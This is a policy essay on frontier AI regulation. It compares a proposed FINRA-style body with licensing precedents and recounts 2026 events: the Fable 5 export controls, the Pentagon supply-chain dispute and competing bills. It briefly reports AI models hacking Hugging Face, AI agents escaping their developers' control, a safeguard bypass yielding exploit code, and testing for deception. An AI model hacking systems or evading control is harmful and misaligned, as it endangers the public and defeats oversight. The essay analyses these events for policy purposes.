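In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026), Hassabis proposes a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA approves firms and people, not products. Its member firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. A firm that sells securities to the public has to join, and its brokers have to pass exams. According to FINRA's *Membership Decision*, FINRA can approve a firm with restrictions, and a firm it turns down can appeal, eventually to the SEC. After approving a firm, FINRA examines it at least once every four years.

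Stockbroking remains competitive, though small firms are losing ground. *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot* (Sokobin, 2026) reports that the number of firms fell by about 6% between 2021 and 2025, to 3,184. The number of small firms fell by 216, slightly more than the whole net decline, while the number of mid-size firms rose. Sokobin, FINRA's chief economist, lists regulatory costs as one likely cause, alongside technology and competition. But 98 new firms joined in 2025, all small, and the industry's revenue nearly doubled over the period.

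FINRA's enforcement may also favor large firms. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) describes a common complaint among small firms that FINRA targets them because they can't afford to fight back. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, who said that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules.

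Unlike FINRA, Hassabis's body would test products. Developers would voluntarily submit their models for up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt those behind the frontier. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry prestige, which would give the companies that have it an advantage over their challengers.

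On July 23, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, called the FINRA model reasonable but raised five problems:

- **Independence.** Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the ratings were far too generous. AI companies that paid for their own tests might get similar treatment.
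- **National security.** A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and it would have to keep some findings secret.
- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept an American industry body as the judge, and the public also cares about jobs and privacy.
- **Access and talent.** Developers currently decide what testers may see, and most of the people able to test frontier models work for companies.
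- **Measurement.** Nobody has a settled science of testing AI, and a model can change after it passes.

Nguyen and colleagues propose funding the standards entirely from outside the industry. Companies could fund shared testing equipment if the same agreement committed them to several years of funding and to giving access to their internal models. This would make it harder for a company to punish a strict tester, but somebody else would have to pay for the standards.

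Industry funding does have advantages. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, which Congress doesn't let agencies pay. His proposed regulator would be funded by a charge on computing providers, so that no single developer would have much financial influence. Most of its board members would be independent, and the president could not remove them. This protection matters more now that the Supreme Court has decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, says every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House.

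But a body independent of the president also gives private people power over their competitors. Under Thomas's plan, frontier developers would elect some of the board, while foreign developers and companies that deploy open models would have to follow the rules but have no vote. An August 2026 essay from the Cato Institute points out that expulsion from FINRA can shut a firm out of its industry. A federal appeals court recently found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Constitution requires more government supervision of a private regulator as its power grows, and that supervision slows the regulator down. The Cato essay suggests that several specialized bodies test models and that a government agency make any decision to block a model.

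The Trump administration considered a FINRA-style AI regulator that would report to the SEC, but the draft executive order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### How AI differs

| | Do experts agree on the tests? | Does the product stay the same? | Is it hard to copy? | Is its use narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Yes, except for some new software | Mostly, and changes need approval | Yes | Yes |
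| Medicine | Yes | Yes | Often not, but each dose needs a factory | Fairly |
| Reactor | Mostly, but nobody can test a meltdown | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Brokerage | Yes, for money and conduct | No, so examiners come back | Fairly, since a rival needs capital and staff | Yes |
| Frontier model | Not yet | No | Not once the weights are public | No |

AI differs most from these precedents in testing. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that regulators could not easily turn a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into something measurable. Tests of AI's hacking ability have since improved a lot, but tests for loss of control are still immature. An AI regulator would have to invent many of its own standards, whereas an FAA inspector can use one that engineers have refined over decades.

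Finance is the better precedent for a product that keeps changing. A developer can give an approved model new tools or weaker safeguards a week later, so a one-time certificate would soon be of little use. Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a company's procedures and continuing to monitor them, which is closer to how FINRA examines a brokerage.

The many uses of an AI model are less of an obstacle to licensing than they seem. About a fifth of American prescriptions are for uses that the FDA never approved, and regulators manage the risk by collecting reports of harm. The regulator Amodei proposes would likewise not have to judge every use of a model, only whether the model posed one of four dangers. The ease of copying a model is a much harder problem. Licensing in all four industries relies on being able to stop a company after a mistake, but a regulator that approved the release of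 a model's weights could not recall the copies.

### Sacks's DMV and the queue

When Sacks mocked the idea of a "DMV for AI", his serious objection was to the wait for approval. (A real DMV licenses drivers and doesn't approve car designs, so it is closer to Howard's idea of regulating use than to Amodei's plan.) Kahn answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though restaurants face more rules than AI companies do. That is true, but restaurants don't need an inspector's approval for each new dish, so the comparison doesn't address the objection about waiting.

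Whether a queue forms depends mostly on staffing. Suppose 16 frontier models a year each need a 30-day review, and a single team reviews them one at a time. The team can finish about 12 a year, so after three years about 12 models are waiting, and the next one would wait about a year. With two teams, there is no lasting queue. The FDA's experience after 1992 suggests that fees and more reviewers reduce delays.

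Aviation's timetable would be far too slow for AI, because a model that waited five years for approval would be obsolete long before anybody could use it. Even a 30-day review would take up a large part of the three or four months by which closed models lead open ones, though developers could save some of that time by having the review run alongside their own testing. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a literal copy of the FAA but fairly weak against a well-funded review with a firm deadline.

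### Whether a license for AI would work

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more basic objection in 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that criminals would ignore a licensing requirement, so regulators would have to monitor data centers for large training runs. As training got cheaper, regulators would have to monitor more and more of the world's computers. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $3 million in seven years. No airliner has ever become cheaper that quickly, and a training run is much easier to hide than an aircraft factory.

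They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most. That would still be far longer than closed developers' current lead, but it would require foreign developers to comply too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that licensing would make some risks worse. If a few approved models ran thousands of applications, one security flaw would expose them all, and a job applicant rejected by one company's software might be rejected everywhere. Aviation had a mild version of this problem when regulators grounded the MAX. Airlines had to park nearly 400 aircraft at once, though they had plenty of others to fly. A society that depended on two or three licensed models would find it much harder to switch one off, and a regulator might hesitate to do it.

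The precedents support the advocates' main point, since licensing has made some dangerous products safer while leaving room for thousands of brokerages and a thriving trade in generic drugs. They don't support the claim that licensing is harmless to competition. Large companies can usually bear the cost more easily, and in nuclear power, changing rules helped stop an industry that was saving lives. For AI, the precedents support short deadlines, a cheaper route for models that add little danger, and a regulator that understands the tests. They give much less support to a general license to train models, because none of these industries had a product that became as cheap to make and as easy to copy as an AI model.

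## Civilian rules now or national security control later

Critics usually compare licensing with leaving developers free. Some safety advocates reply that this freedom won't last, because no government will leave a technology this powerful to private companies. On their view, the real choice is between open, limited civilian rules that legislators write early and secretive control that officials impose in a crisis. The argument has four premises:

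1. Very powerful AI matters too much to national security for governments to leave it alone.
2. Without a law that sets out how they may intervene, officials will use whatever powers they already have, often suddenly and in private.
3. A law written in advance can require clear grounds, public reasons and a right of appeal.
4. Once such a law exists, officials will use it instead of their older powers.

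Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the first premise in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence, perhaps with the AI companies as contractors. He welcomed this because he trusted the military chain of command more than a few chief executives, so he did not use the forecast to argue for civilian rules.

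Anthropic came closer to making this comparison in *The Case for Targeted Regulation* (October 2024), which urged governments to act within 18 months. It warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress without preventing harm. Since June 2026, lawyers and policy analysts have made the comparison more explicitly than most safety advocates. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only "one-off, private directives" to use. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation that "binds the next administration as well as this one".

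The argument depends on its fourth premise, which gets the least attention. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI crisis in the next few years, and officials would respond to a crisis with secretive control 80% of the time without a civilian law and 60% of the time with one. The law then lowers the chance of such control from 40% to 30%. But officials could also use the law to impose secretive control when there is no crisis. If they would do so in more than 20% of those cases, the law raises the overall chance of secretive control.

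### Export controls on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected defenders. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter restricting foreigners' access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

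The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the government's letter gave no specific details and that the researchers had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known. A later Anthropic post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw in one case, but that every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed.

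The department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a single company by private letter that it needs a license, effective immediately. It had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law covers such access, since a customer who sends Fable a question never receives the model's weights. The department also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, although its order covered every foreigner. Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible.

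Anthropic got no notice or hearing. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order because such letters don't require their review, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic could have sued, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, which leaves narrower grounds for a lawsuit. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23.

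When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of the government's AI testing center. But Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts did not share its alarm.

The department lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, a lot of computing power and staff to help with tests.

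If the government had used a civilian law like the one Anthropic had proposed two days before the order, the outcome would probably have been different. Officials would have needed one of the law's listed grounds, and an emergency order would have needed a court's approval to last. If Anthropic's account is right, the evidence was too weak to meet these requirements. If Sacks's account is right, a court might have upheld the order, but the public would have learned the reason for it. But the proposed law would not have stopped the department from using export controls instead.

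The government could also restrict a model without issuing an order. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. The company did so under pressure from the administration, but there was no formal order it could appeal. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

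### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. In fall 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. A federal judge later pointed out that using the act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security instead of as a threat to it.

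Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military. This is a serious point, and it resembles the critics' fear of unelected companies. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the armed forces when it reserves control over lawful uses. But the department could have dealt with that uncertainty by buying from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

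Hegseth made the designation on March 3 under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had not given it a hearing first. The government had set out its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, and had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside military systems. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model, so its two restrictions existed only in the contract.

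The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation two to one on September 25. The law at issue covers attempts to sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this required hostile intent, but the majority held that it depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she objected that this reading makes a contractor a security risk merely for being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

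Anthropic could appeal the designation, but only after it had taken effect. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

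Laws on surveillance and weapons might have changed this, but a law on testing models before release would not have, because the dispute was about what the military could do with a model it already had. In his June essay, Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and closing the loophole that lets the government buy Americans' data from private companies for bulk analysis. If Congress had already done both, "all lawful uses" would have excluded much of what Anthropic objected to. The two sides would still have disagreed about autonomous weapons abroad, because Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable to use in them.

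### Senator Warner's Secure AI Act

On July 21, 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia presented a bill that mixes civilian rules with national security control. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes its main provisions. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. A civilian board under the standards agency NIST would design the tests for deciding which models the bill covers, and NIST would keep a public registry of those models.

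The bill would create a new legal power, but a weaker one than the Commerce Department used against Fable. The NSA could recommend fixes but could not require them or block a release. A developer that refused access would get a warning and seven days to comply, then face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. At its summer revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $100,000 about every 49 seconds. The bill includes no procedure for disputing the test results and doesn't specify what happens if the NSA hasn't finished within 21 days.

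If Congress passed the bill, it would be the early law that advocates want, with published criteria and a known timetable. But it would send the weights to the NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. The NSA has lost dangerous tools before. In 2017 somebody published EternalBlue, a hacking tool the agency had developed, and within weeks attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England. A purely civilian version could have the government's testing center examine models on the developer's own servers, so that the government would still learn what a model can do without getting a copy it could use or lose control of.

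### Whether civilian rules become the machinery of control

Critics can object that early rules give officials the tools for later control. The best historical support for this is the economist Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which argues that the American government grows in each crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its earlier size, because new agencies, laws and expectations remain. Officials can also reuse the powers in a quite different emergency. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce with Germany and its allies, and Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close every bank in the United States.

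Higgs's history supports both sides. If crises produce powers that last, that is a good reason to write careful rules before the next one. But the 1917 act also shows that officials may later use a law in ways Congress never considered. The Defense Production Act is a similar example. Congress passed it in 1950, President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, and Hegseth threatened to use it in 2026 to take away a developer's right to set conditions.

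Some advocates openly want rules that can expand. Amodei writes that AI may come to look like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and require more aggressive measures, and that governments should lay the foundations now for a faster response. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argues for "radical efforts to preserve optionality", according to *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*. Critics may see preserving the government's options as building the means of control in advance.

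The parts of a testing regime differ in how easily officials could convert them:

| Part | Why testers want it | How officials could misuse it | Most useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | To know which models need testing | As a list of companies to pressure | Publish it, and collect little beyond the model and its maker |
| Private test results | To find dangerous abilities | As secret grounds for restricting a company they dislike | Let the developer see and contest the results |
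| Copies of the weights | To examine a model without its safeguards | To run it for hacking or surveillance | Leave the weights with the developer |
| Power to block | To stop a dangerous release | To trade approval for political favors | Fixed grounds and a quick court decision |

One way to judge these parts is by how much they add to officials' existing powers. A registry adds very little, since the leading developers are already well known. Giving an agency copies of the weights adds the most, because it can then use the model without asking anyone, and outsiders can't easily check that it has deleted its copy.

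Whether a licensing law would add to the government's power to block models is harder to judge. The government blocked a model in June 2026 without such a law, but the legal basis for that order was doubtful, and a statute would remove the doubt. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that can cut off a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which might begin as reasonable safety demands and end as limits on speech. Anthropic's promises in June could be an early example, though the company presents them as partly a continuation of existing work.

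Not all advocates ask for limits on the officials who would regulate AI. On September 16, a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate through Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. It did not ask for appeals, court enforcement or any other restraint on the officials who would set the standards. The letter listed minimum demands, but the promise of limited rules is less convincing when its supporters do not include the limits in what they ask for.

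### What courts can and can't prevent

Advocates can answer that a statute at least gives judges something to enforce. Shortly before the Fable order, an article in Just Security predicted that if the government tried to require permits for AI models without plausible statutory backing, courts would quickly stop it. The prediction was reasonable, but the administration found a statute that arguably provided that backing, and Anthropic complied the same night.

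Judge Lin's ruling is the best evidence that limits work. She made the government give its reasons and rejected most of them. But courts take time, while an order can take effect at once. Lin's first ruling for Anthropic came on March 26, 17 days after the company sued, and the whole Fable suspension lasted only 18 days. A company that needs the government's goodwill may also prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June.

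The D.C. Circuit's ruling shows how much depends on a law's wording. Congress had defined a supply-chain risk, but two judges still read "manipulate" broadly enough to include enforcing a contract. A testing law that let officials block models posing "unacceptable risks", Amodei's phrase in his essay, would invite similarly broad readings. Specific grounds, such as a measured ability to help a novice make a particular class of pathogen, are harder to interpret broadly, but they can miss dangers that nobody foresaw. Safety advocates tend to want broad powers for that reason, but such powers are also easier to abuse.

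### The record of 2026

Events have strongly supported the first two premises. The government restricted two developers' models within a month, largely in private. Aschenbrenner was right that national security officials would get involved. There was no government-run project by December 2026, though his deadline has not passed. So far the government has controlled who may use certain models while leaving companies to build them, and it has treated a leading developer as an enemy more than as a partner.

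The fourth premise has much less support. California's transparency law took effect in January 2026, before the government acted against Anthropic in either dispute. It did not change what officials did, though a state law could hardly have restrained the Pentagon. The EU's civilian AI law is the broadest, but it leaves national security to member states. Few frontier developers are European, so nobody has seen what those states would do in a crisis.

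In the United States, civilian oversight and national security control have grown together. On June 2 Trump ordered the voluntary testing scheme. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that he also stated that nothing in the order authorized mandatory licensing. Ten days later the government imposed the export controls on Fable. In July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path set out in the June order. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) reports that the administration had still not published the framework by October 13.

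Officials used an old national security power to make a voluntary civilian scheme hard to refuse. This is close to what critics feared, which was that officials would convert a civilian licensing law into a national security tool. But Congress had passed no safety legislation, so critics can't blame such legislation for the control that appeared in 2026.

Congress may give the government more power over AI models. In July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a similar power to block models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Before either proposal, the government had shown that it could switch off a model. If Congress passes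 either one and leaves export controls as they are, officials will have two ways to stop a release and can choose whichever has fewer safeguards.

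## From licensing to transparency and on to mandatory testing, 2023 to 2026

Safety advocates asked for governments to have the power to block models in 2023, had mostly stopped asking by 2025, and asked again in 2026. To critics this looks like a tactical retreat. Whether that is fair depends on why the advocates changed course. They may have accepted that licensing concentrates power, lost a political fight, or learned something new about the models. If they dropped licensing because it concentrates power, they would need a new answer to that objection before asking for it again, but not if they were waiting for votes or evidence.

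### Licensing in 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits, but did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued that the government should instead regulate risky uses of AI and did not need a new agency.

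*Frontier AI Regulation* came out that July. Markus Anderljung led its roughly two dozen authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper was more cautious about licensing than Altman. It argued that licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other regulation looked inadequate, and that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger warranted. Howard was attacking a stronger proposal than the paper made for 2023, but he was right about where its reasoning could lead.

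The paper said little about concentration of power. Cullen O'Keefe, one of its lead authors, pointed out in a later online exchange that a single page acknowledges each of Howard's main objections. He conceded that the authors should have discussed centralization more, but still thought there was a good case for some forms of licensing. His own first major publication in the field, which came before Howard raised the issue publicly, was about the danger of AI centralizing power. O'Keefe complained that when the authors asked Howard whether he would still publish a model that turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like the right to vote, Howard answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb, which leaves open what to do if he is wrong.

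O'Keefe's debate opponent, who had become more sympathetic to Howard over time, replied that one page was never going to satisfy someone who thinks centralization is the main issue. This seems right. O'Keefe, a prominent advocate of licensing, had considered Howard's objection about power and kept his position.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, already asked for less than a license. Nobody would have needed permission to train or release a model. Instead, a developer of a covered model would have had to:

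- write a safety plan and assess the model's risks before releasing it;
- take reasonable precautions, and hire an outside auditor to check its compliance;
- be able to shut the model down completely;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours;
- not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system.

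Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that regulating frontier models should be left to the federal government. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised a version of the power objection, warning that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers, which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. Developers might not publish a model's weights if they could be liable for what strangers did with it. Wiener's amendments reduced this problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Li's worry was reasonable, but the giants that the bill would supposedly have entrenched mostly opposed it.

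In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the bill by dropping a proposed new regulator and letting the state sue mainly after harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of its requests, and Anthropic then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill left out smaller models. His stated objection was a reason to cover more developers, whereas critics who fear concentrated power usually want rules to cover fewer.

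### Disclosure instead of permission

The laws that followed no longer included the power to forbid a release. Anthropic published a transparency proposal for legislators in July 2025. CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI and found that Anthropic's proposal and the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul were the lightest. Anthropic's was the only one without security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft.

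California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. The version New York's legislature first passed banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators removed theirs after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which it approved in 2026.

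Under a pure disclosure law, a developer can announce that its model is dangerous and release it anyway, as long as its own safety plan allows this and it tells the truth. Such a law makes developers' conduct more visible but gives officials little power to abuse, so it is a good answer to critics who fear the state but does little to reassure those who fear the companies.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons why he had settled for transparency. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. It was also hard to persuade policymakers and other companies that anything beyond a hands-off approach made sense. He wrote that transparency and similar measures were "not enough" but "felt like all that was possible". He did not say that licensing had seemed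 likely to concentrate power.

Anthropic's requests over SB 1047 fit Amodei's account, since the company was already arguing against detailed rules written in advance, though people tend to describe their past choices as more principled than they were. The politics also fit his account. A licensing bill would have had almost no chance in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and Trump, in December, ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court. Altman had changed his public position by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

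Some advocates had non-political reasons for objecting to licensing. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that most agencies had the expertise to license AI, an objection that would weaken if agencies became better at testing.

### The return of testing in 2026

Amodei writes that the risks are "clearly here" and that it is time to go beyond transparency. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability he thinks proved that AI models matter to national strategy. He expects biological risks to follow, perhaps soon. The evidence is good for hacking but weaker for biology, where the laboratory trials had not shown that AI gives novices much practical help.

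Political opinion was moving at the same time. CSIS recounts that after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would allow the public release of models with serious security implications only "after they've been proven safe". That would have been close to licensing, but executive order 14409, which Trump signed in June, was voluntary. Mythos Preview produced both the new evidence and the political opening, so nobody can say which of them moved Anthropic.

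The order had weaknesses that critics of licensing would recognize. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models to ask for, and can then examine them for up to 30 days before their developers give them to "trusted partners". The director of the NSA sets the standard for the test and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. The order also gives no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation proposes that the tests be assessed by research centers that depend on government funding rather than on AI companies, and asks NIST to publish criteria for partners. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the White House finalized the framework for these reviews in August but kept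 the text secret.

The break-ins then made stronger rules easier to propose. State legislators had dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, but Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan House bill revived it after the hack of Hugging Face in July. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules, including required evaluations before a model's release. In a little over three years, OpenAI had moved from supporting licensing to opposing government approval, then most of the way back.

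Others wanted to stop the most powerful systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence. A ban that everyone obeyed would leave no company or government holding the technology, which addresses the power objection more directly than a license does. But someone would have to inspect the world's large data centers to enforce it, and a government that secretly broke the ban would have no rivals with the technology.

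### From the September accord to the December bills

The White House still preferred agreements to laws. On September 29 it announced another executive order and an accord with six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A new task force will carry out the accord, and it may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

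On December 3 the task force agreed on deadlines with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding.

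The proposals in Congress got stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that had been put forward by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had given his reasons for legislating in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). They included AI agents that developers had lost control of, warnings from the industry, and Congress's failure to regulate social media.

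The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The models would have to meet government standards. The testing center could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The plan is much more intrusive than the one Altman described in 2023, but it also addresses the danger of a company keeping its best model for itself, which many release rules miss.

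The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, although it too includes a power to block. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the act would have overridden state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Keeping state laws makes it harder for a company to escape regulation by capturing one federal agency, but complying with many different rules is easiest for the largest companies.

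Some lawmakers still mainly want more information. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government's testing center track how well AI systems can develop their own successors. According to Whitesides's office, the bill responds to the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures.

### The plans of 2023 and 2026 compared

The 2026 plans differ from one another at least as much as they differ from the 2023 licensing idea. The table uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act because a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes that version's emergency procedure in detail.

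| | *Frontier AI Regulation*, licensing option (2023) | White House review (June 2026) | Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A licensing authority | The NSA's director decides which models to examine | A court, at an agency's request, except in emergencies | The Secretary of Commerce |
| On what grounds | Safety standards still to be written | A classified test of hacking ability | Listed violations, or a significant risk that the developer or its evaluator has found | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
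| What appeal | Not worked out | None made public | Fast-track court review | A hearing, then the federal courts |
| Who is exempt | Developers behind the frontier | Anyone who declines, and at first open models | Developers below its computing or money thresholds | Developers that have not exceeded 10^26 FLOP |
| If officials do nothing | The model stays unreleased | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead |

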